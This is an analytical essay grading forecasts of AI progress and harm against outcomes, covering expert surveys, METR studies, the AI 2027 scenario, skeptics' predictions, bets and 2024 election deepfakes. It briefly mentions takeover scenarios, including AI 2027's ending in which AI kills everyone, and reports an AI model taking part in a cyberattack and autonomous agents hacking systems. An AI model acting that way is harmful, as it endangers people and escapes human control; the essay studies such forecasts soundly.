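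| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous.

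The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors offset each other in the combined forecast, so a different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a worse one.

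Some of the results are also uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median respondent's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher. These problems are too small to reverse the overall finding, but they make errors of a few points weak evidence.

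Respondents made a much larger error about revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an outdated number for OpenAI, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error. Most of the error came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone expected.

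But respondents expected the public to become more worried than it did. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or AI safety concerns to alarm the public. People who worry about AI may overestimate how much attention others pay to it, although Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number.

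Just over a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, so respondents were about as confident as they should have been. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. However, each percentage is based on a single outcome.

Epoch AI also checked whether respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had forecast the benchmarks better or worse than the rest. This short-timelines group tended to predict faster progress. Its average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for respondents with longer timelines. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39), so there is no real evidence that either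 was better.

That comparison is weak evidence about the wider dispute, because most of the respondents with "longer" timelines still expected human-level machines before 2040. People with long timelines can also forecast high benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with forecasters who expect faster progress to his view that benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Someone with his view could predict every score in the table correctly and still think human-level AI is decades away.

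The survey is good evidence against the claim that concerned people habitually exaggerate how fast AI will progress, at least when forecasting one year ahead. It isn't evidence that they forecast better than skeptics, because no comparable group of skeptics answered the questions. The respondents also chose to spend time forecasting AI, so they may have followed the field more closely than most concerned people. AI Digest is now running a 2026 edition, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but most of its questions can't be scored until the year is over.

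### An expert panel that keeps forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and will run through 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

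Experts in different professions make similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters mostly agree with the experts, and tend to expect less progress where they differ. The public expects even less progress, with forecasts below the experts' in 71% of comparisons.

The panel's first big surprise came within months, on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the benchmark's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the forecasts. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median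 expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

The jump is less impressive when counted in problems. A reader pointed out in a comment on FRI's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would mean solving about two. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the final answer is the best score by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts should have allowed for that, but their forecasts were still too low.

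LEAP has also asked about time horizons, which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses to track progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when FRI opened a survey on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

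These forecasts have not resolved yet, but the record can't go down unless METR revises its measurements. The public's median is already too low, and another improvement of about 13% would make all three medians too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives forecasts for when the record will reach eight hours, which is less than one and a half doublings above the current record. The median expert expects this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

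Even forecasters who expect rapid progress have underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a prediction, made a month earlier, that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, so the prediction allowed for some acceleration. Within weeks, it looked too low.

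The LEAP panelists have also come to expect more from AI, on average. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked them how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals hardly changed their forecasts, though about 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

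The new forecasts have not resolved, so nobody knows yet whether they are better. But unbiased forecasters should not revise predictably in one direction. If LEAP's superforecasters keep raising their forecasts every year, that would suggest they keep starting too low. One upward revision is weak evidence, since everyone was reacting to the same nine months of news. After this revision, though, superforecasters are a poorer proxy for people who expect slow progress. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, their median date for it is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

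### The scenario question

FRI misworded one of LEAP's most widely quoted findings. It reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. But FRI had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, showed that the two questions can have quite different answers.

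Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is the best answer under FRI's scoring rule because the rule penalizes squared errors. If FRI had penalized absolute errors instead, the best answer would have been 20%. So the same belief can produce an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how the expert reads the question and how FRI scores it. At least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question.

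FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that a panel vote can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid, and that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked the experts directly for their own probability. That seems right, because scoring an answer is not much use if we can't tell which belief it reflects.

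Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objects that the "slow" scenario isn't slow. For example, it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which the Metaculus community did not expect until about 2032. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose, and the description may have led others to treat fast progress as normal. Answers to the scenario question therefore can't show whether the panel's beliefs lean fast or slow. These objections don't apply to the questions about LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, whose answers are numbers that anyone can check.

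In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress and reached a conclusion similar to FRI's. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he concludes that his own numerical predictions were too low as well.

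### When experts expected too much

The best-known error in the other direction comes from an experiment by METR. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published that July, reported that the developers had predicted AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

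After finishing, the developers still wrongly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their mistake suggests that when people report in surveys how much AI helps them, they could be badly wrong, even if they use it every day.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI, but even the lower end is far from what the experts predicted. The setting was also unusual, because people who know a large project thoroughly have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't. The experts knew about the setting, though, and should have taken it into account. Economists and computer scientists made almost identical predictions, even though economists have a reputation for being less excited about AI.

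This error is compatible with the benchmark results, because a tool can become much more capable without becoming equally useful. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, whereas real projects involve unwritten standards and a lot of reviewing. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. METR's trial fits that description well, but the revenue figures don't, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even a group of enthusiasts had expected.

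METR repeated the experiment with more developers from August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now appeared to finish about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR also considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The missing tasks are probably ones where AI helps most, so the true speed-up may be larger. The experts' predictions were badly wrong for early 2025, but if the speed-up is larger, they may have been only a year or two early.

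## What do public predictions and bets show?

Most people who argue about AI risk in public don't take part in forecasting tournaments. They make predictions in essays, newsletters and bets, where they choose the questions and often grade the answers themselves. This makes their records harder to score, but those records include the forecasts readers are most likely to know.

An outsider can grade a prediction fairly only if it has a date, a threshold, a probability, a named judge and a record that its author can't edit. Without a date, "AI will hit a wall" can never turn out wrong. If there is no threshold, two people can look at the same events and disagree about whether the prediction came true. The probability shows how confident the author was, and the judge settles borderline cases. Hardly any public predictions about AI meet all of these requirements.

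### How AI 2027 compared with 2025

The fullest set of dated predictions from the concerned camp is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending, it kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

The AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It used a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if the scenario predicted that something would take six months and it took ten, the multiplier is 0.6. The overall multiplier for the numerical predictions was about 0.65.

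That figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's method was sensible, because computing power matters less to the forecast than what AI can do with it, and the method gave the less flattering number. But the choice shifts the forecast by about a year. Superintelligence arrives about 33 months into the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029, while at 84% it would arrive in mid-2028.

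The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose by less than a fifth of that, to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. But the company's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and computing power mostly grew on schedule.

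The lowest score, about 17%, was for the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. This score is misleading because the forecasters had decided since publication that AI was less useful to researchers in early 2025 than they had thought. Their estimate for the end of the year was therefore close to their original estimate for the beginning, and the score would have been low even if the speed-up had grown as fast as they predicted. Misjudging the starting point was a real error, but a different one from expecting progress to be six times faster than it was.

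METR's 80% time horizon has two scores because the published graph of the forecast contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace that the forecast's model actually implied. The first number is the fairer grade for the public forecast, since readers saw that graph. Just after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, an outsider, tdko (2025), pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that the graph had the horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, while the best model at the time managed 25 minutes. The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

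The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these grades are weaker evidence. AI 2027 had predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models, and a reader commented that it never specified how often. The authors admitted that some of the other predictions they counted as successes were already true when they published. They also recorded some misses. For example, they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated that the actual lead was at most two months.

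### Did the authors believe their own scenario?

The AI 2027 team never considered the scenario their median forecast, so a pace of 65% does not by itself show that they expected too much. *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Other team members' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

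Kokotajlo's median implies that he expected progress at roughly 70% of the scenario's speed, since his date of mid-2028 is about 39 months after publication and the scenario's date of mid-2027 is about 27. The observed pace of 65% is close to that, and faster than his more cautious colleagues expected. The scenario was too fast for 2025, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues' own forecasts were not obviously too fast.

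In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt (2025) rejects this defence, arguing that wide margins of error don't change the fact that AI 2027 puts superintelligence around 2027. He also objects that the pages of statistics behind the scenario rest on guesses. For example, the forecast gives probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% to four ways in which AI might advance from excellent programmer to excellent researcher. Lunt suspects that people choose numbers like these when they have no idea and are just dividing 100% by the number of options. His complaint about how the date was presented seems fair, because most people who heard of AI 2027 heard only the year.

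The grading also can't settle Lunt's deeper objection. He attacks the scenario's guesses about what happens after AI automates programming, and accurate predictions about revenue or benchmarks in 2025 don't test those guesses. The scenario's events for 2025 are unremarkable, and many people who reject its ending would have predicted similar ones.

### The forecasts change direction

The authors moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025. In January 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed a report from *The Guardian* under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The new forecast was that AI would program autonomously in the early 2030s and reach superintelligence in 2034.

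The shift to later dates lasted about three months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's date moved mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than he and his co-authors expected. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), his median was November 2027, Eli Lifland's was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029.

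The grade for AI 2027 rose too. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70–90%, but this figure leaves out old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but it makes the figure a poor measure of the scenario's accuracy, because it drops the SWE-bench forecast, one of the scenario's clearest failures. Some of the improvement from 65% may therefore come from the change in which predictions are counted.

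There were also new misses in the August grading. The largest was an overestimate of how much the public would care about AI, a mistake that participants in AI Digest's survey also made. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. They thought their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

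In November the scenario began to look too slow. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

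Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that an acceleration of 1.7 is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, they had used a model to forecast how much AI would speed up progress by November, and even Kokotajlo's version put the chance of 1.7 or more below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If METR is right, some of the most concerned forecasters in the field had greatly underestimated progress.

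METR may not be right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Help with AI research had also been one of the weakest items in the August grading. The authors probably changed their estimate of something nobody can observe directly because they had a new source of evidence, since the world is unlikely to have changed so much in three months.

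But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data on how OpenAI's staff work with AI, and found that models complete far shorter tasks there than AI 2027 or METR's benchmark trend would imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than either predicted. Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, whereas METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. AI 2027 is either well ahead of reality or several months behind it, depending on which company and measure a grader picks.

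In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that many people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting. If he is right, those forecasters leaned towards slow progress for most of 2026.

### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

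People took AI 2027 seriously partly because Kokotajlo had made good predictions before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed its claims and concluded that the technical ones held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not.

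Kokotajlo predicted that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. He also predicted that by 2023 revenue would cover training runs costing more than $100 million, and that the largest run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nardo counts all of these as correct. Even Lunt calls the 2021 forecast quite accurate, and thinks it did better than AI 2027 because Kokotajlo relied more on intuition.

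Kokotajlo also underestimated some technical progress. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero placed in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. His forecasts about society were less accurate. He has said that AI propaganda turned out less effective than he feared.

Nardo attributes the difference to method. Forecasters in this community did well on capabilities by extending steady trends, even when the result sounded like science fiction, but politics has few such trends. Nardo belongs to this community, so the verdict on its political forecasts is self-criticism. The evidence is also a single forecast by one person, which became famous after it turned out well, while other people's scenarios for the 2020s are no longer read.

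### What skeptics predicted

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that large language models are unreliable, has made more dated predictions than most skeptics. In March 2024 he forecast that by the end of that year several companies would have models about as good as GPT-4, that a price war would follow, and that there would be no robust solution to models making things up. He was broadly right on all three. He also predicted that there would be no massive advance, which is harder to grade because GPT-5 did not appear until 2025, but OpenAI announced o3, the model behind the sudden jump on FrontierMath, in December 2024.

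On January 1, 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, sorted into high, medium and low confidence. He was confident that artificial general intelligence would not arrive, and that companies would hype AI agents that remained unreliable outside narrow uses. Both predictions did well. However, AI 2027 also predicted agents that would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and its authors credited themselves for that. When both sides predict the same thing, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the outcome can't favour either side.

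Some of Marcus's other predictions now look wrong. In December 2022, before the release of GPT-4, he wrote that developers would not be able to reliably connect its output to other programs. Within a few months they were doing this routinely, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, which works by running other software, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. Marcus could still defend the prediction, because he never specified what error rate would count as "reliably".

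Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027 are more sweeping. He expects language models to plateau because he thinks they are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at forming new connections between ideas. He predicts that AI will not substantially speed up software projects, outperform most AI researchers or programmers, or make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. He also expects it to keep doing well on exams and mathematics competitions, so rising benchmark scores don't contradict his predictions.

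Few of these predictions come with a probability, and nobody has been named to judge them. Some are still precise enough to grade, such as Lunt's forecast that the market for AI companions will at least double. His prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens" is harder to grade, because some readers would count the 2026 hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents as refuting it and others would not. His prediction that AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving" looks doubtful after METR's report, but the forecast runs for another year. So far he has been right that the Chinese government would not behave as it does in AI 2027.

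Marcus and Lunt are both skeptical about the speed of AI progress, but neither is a straightforward member of the skeptical camp. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Lunt writes that AI will eventually be a major problem, and that its arriving later doesn't change what people should do about safety. We can therefore learn little from their records about people who consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

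### What a bet shows about a belief

Bets improve on essays because both parties must agree on the terms. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams, and it earned a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took one and got an A. Caplan had won all of the roughly twenty public bets he had settled by then, but he wrote that he expected to lose this one.

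This was a serious mistake about the speed of progress, but the bet's terms don't show how serious. Accepting even odds implies only that Caplan thought Barnett's side had less than a 50% chance of winning. He might have believed 45% or 2%, and a forecast of 2% would score much worse.

The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has more precise terms. At the end of 2024, they agreed on ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

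With these stakes, Brundage breaks even on average only if AI's chance of success is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. If he cared only about the money, he must have believed the chance was at least that high. Marcus needed only to believe it was below 91%, so he could win without having been much of a skeptic. Money for charity is also a weak incentive, and either man might have accepted poor odds to make a point in public. The bet remains open.

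Betting is also harder for people who expect a catastrophe, because they can't collect their winnings if they are right. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that this would not appeal to anyone who expects doom soon after powerful AI arrives. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

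For Yudkowsky, the bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, the rate at which a debt doubles in 13 years. As the Forum commenter noted, a bank may offer better terms, and a bank loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended. Yudkowsky's willingness to borrow from Caplan is therefore little evidence of his probability of doom. The bet also can't embarrass Caplan, because nobody would be alive to notice if he were wrong.

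### A disagreement within the concerned camp

Yudkowsky also made a forecast about the speed of AI progress that has now resolved. He and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, spent much of late 2021 debating whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

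AI systems reached the gold standard in time, so the likelihood ratio is at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. This is modest evidence that he had the better view of progress in mathematics, though he also considered the result unlikely. If no AI had succeeded, the evidence in Christiano's favour would have been even weaker, because 92% is only 1.1 times 84%.

The result is not evidence for or against concern about catastrophe, because both men belonged to the concerned camp. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He remained concerned after losing on the olympiad. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted him as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government.

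### Why these records don't add up to a score

Counting each camp's hits and misses would show little, because neither camp has to answer the other's questions. Skeptics mostly predict that things won't happen. Since most dramatic events don't happen, skeptics can build up a good record over a single year without knowing anything about AI. Concerned people mostly predict that things will happen, and they can pad their records by predicting trends that are already under way.

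The people who make these predictions also influence one another. Mother Jones describes those who fear extreme risks from AI as a small world, and a single METR report changed many of their forecasts at once. If ten of them are wrong about 2027, that will be closer to one shared error than to ten independent ones.

Counting only famous predictions distorts the results further. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of the twelve had settled, and only one, about olympiad gold, had come true. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code. All five were predictions that AI would achieve something, so the settled predictions include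 no failed ones by skeptics.

The ledger uses fixed deadlines, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a complete miss, even though it may have been closer than the forecast of someone who expected the same thing to take twenty years. The 20% success rate may therefore make prominent optimists about AI progress look like worse forecasters than they are. Todd judged the leaders of AI companies much more favorably, finding that their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

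## How well have AI harms and incidents been forecast?

Nearly all the predictions graded so far concern what AI can do and how fast it improves. Forecasts of harm matter more to the dispute between the camps, because the two groups in FRI's 2023 project largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century but disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks powerful AI is hard to control should probably expect more accidents along the way than someone who thinks it is easy to control.

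There is much less data on AI harms than on benchmark performance. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every new model, but serious incidents are rare, and the companies and victims involved may not disclose them. Epoch AI suspects that AI Digest's respondents predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores partly because they had less reliable data to extrapolate from.

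### Risk levels and public concern in 2025

AI Digest's survey took its risk questions from OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level in each area by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
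|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | −0.40 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, on Epoch AI's reading | −0.70 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | −0.35 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category | |

The mean signed error on the three resolved questions is −0.48, so the forecasters, most of whom were concerned about AI risk, underestimated it on average. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. But three questions are very few, and all three levels would have risen about 12% of the time even if the forecast probabilities were correct and the questions independent. The questions are also not fully independent, because the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings both depend heavily on how well models write code and use computers.

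The weapons result is also debatable. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organizers' May update, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) expected that question to resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its framework in April and now tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard. Without this question, the mean signed error is still negative, at −0.38.

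Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the "high" level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect that to happen so soon.

A developer's own rating is a weak measure of harm. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and changed the rules four months into the forecast period. It can also decline to give a rating. After one of its models took part in a cyberattack in July 2026, a reporter asked whether the model had reached the "critical" level, and the company did not respond, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The ratings also describe what a model could do before the company adds safeguards, so forecasts of them were in effect forecasts of capability, and every rating could rise in a year when AI hurt nobody.

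Respondents erred in the opposite direction on public concern. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll to more than quadruple, to 2%, the level of crime and education in April 2025, according to Binksmith and colleagues. The share rose by about half, from roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. This was an error in forecasting how people react to AI, and their reaction can be weaker or stronger than the danger warrants.

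### Propaganda and the 2024 elections

The clearest overestimate of harm by a member of the concerned camp is in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. The forecast was mostly right about the technology, but it also included a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which *Introducing AI 2027* concedes "failed to materialize". In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo pointed out that AI 2027 did not repeat this error, since its scenario did not show much AI propaganda by mid-2026.

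Far more people made a similar mistake about the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's biggest short-term risk (Raina, *Year of elections*, 2024). It also ranked the AI-generated kind as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year, according to the Munich Security Conference. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media, feared that a fake image or recording released around election day would "set the world on fire". In December, WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* reported that the expected wave of deceptive fakes had not really arrived.

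The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted this, arguing that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, which is the harder part. After the US election, they examined all 78 cases in a database of political AI use around the world. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 involved no intent to deceive. Some were satire, and in Venezuela journalists had used AI avatars to avoid government retribution. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that anyone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor.

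They were grading their own prediction, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI disinformation campaigns in the British, French and European elections but, according to CTech, saw no evidence that they significantly affected the results. CIVICUS's *Future-proofing elections against deepfake disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases across 50 countries, and Meta's finding that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms.

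Some dispute that deepfakes mattered so little. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) calls them a cornerstone of that year's Indian elections, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan say that Indians used them more for trolling than for spreading falsehoods. These accounts could both be true, since campaigns can use a lot of AI without fooling many people. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) found that deepfake activity spiked before key events in the US presidential election, and that likes and comments surged too. This is evidence that deepfakes attracted attention, but not that they changed anyone's vote.

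*Generative Propaganda* (2025) agrees that deceptive deepfakes were less common than fact-checkers and journalists had expected, but disputes the usual explanations, including Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution. It finds that political consultants, influencers and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious or used it for promotion, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. If that is the main reason, deceptive fakes could become common wherever those risks diminish. In that case, the people who warned about deepfakes would have been right about the danger but underestimated how much existing laws and norms would restrain it.

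These failed warnings are only weak evidence against the concerned camp. The World Economic Forum gave a ranking rather than a probability, and many people who don't worry about extinction also feared deepfakes. The Forum on Information and Democracy cites a British study in which 87.4% of people were concerned about them. The failed warnings are better evidence that the public and its institutions can overestimate a vivid, well-publicized AI harm.

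### When AI agents broke into real systems

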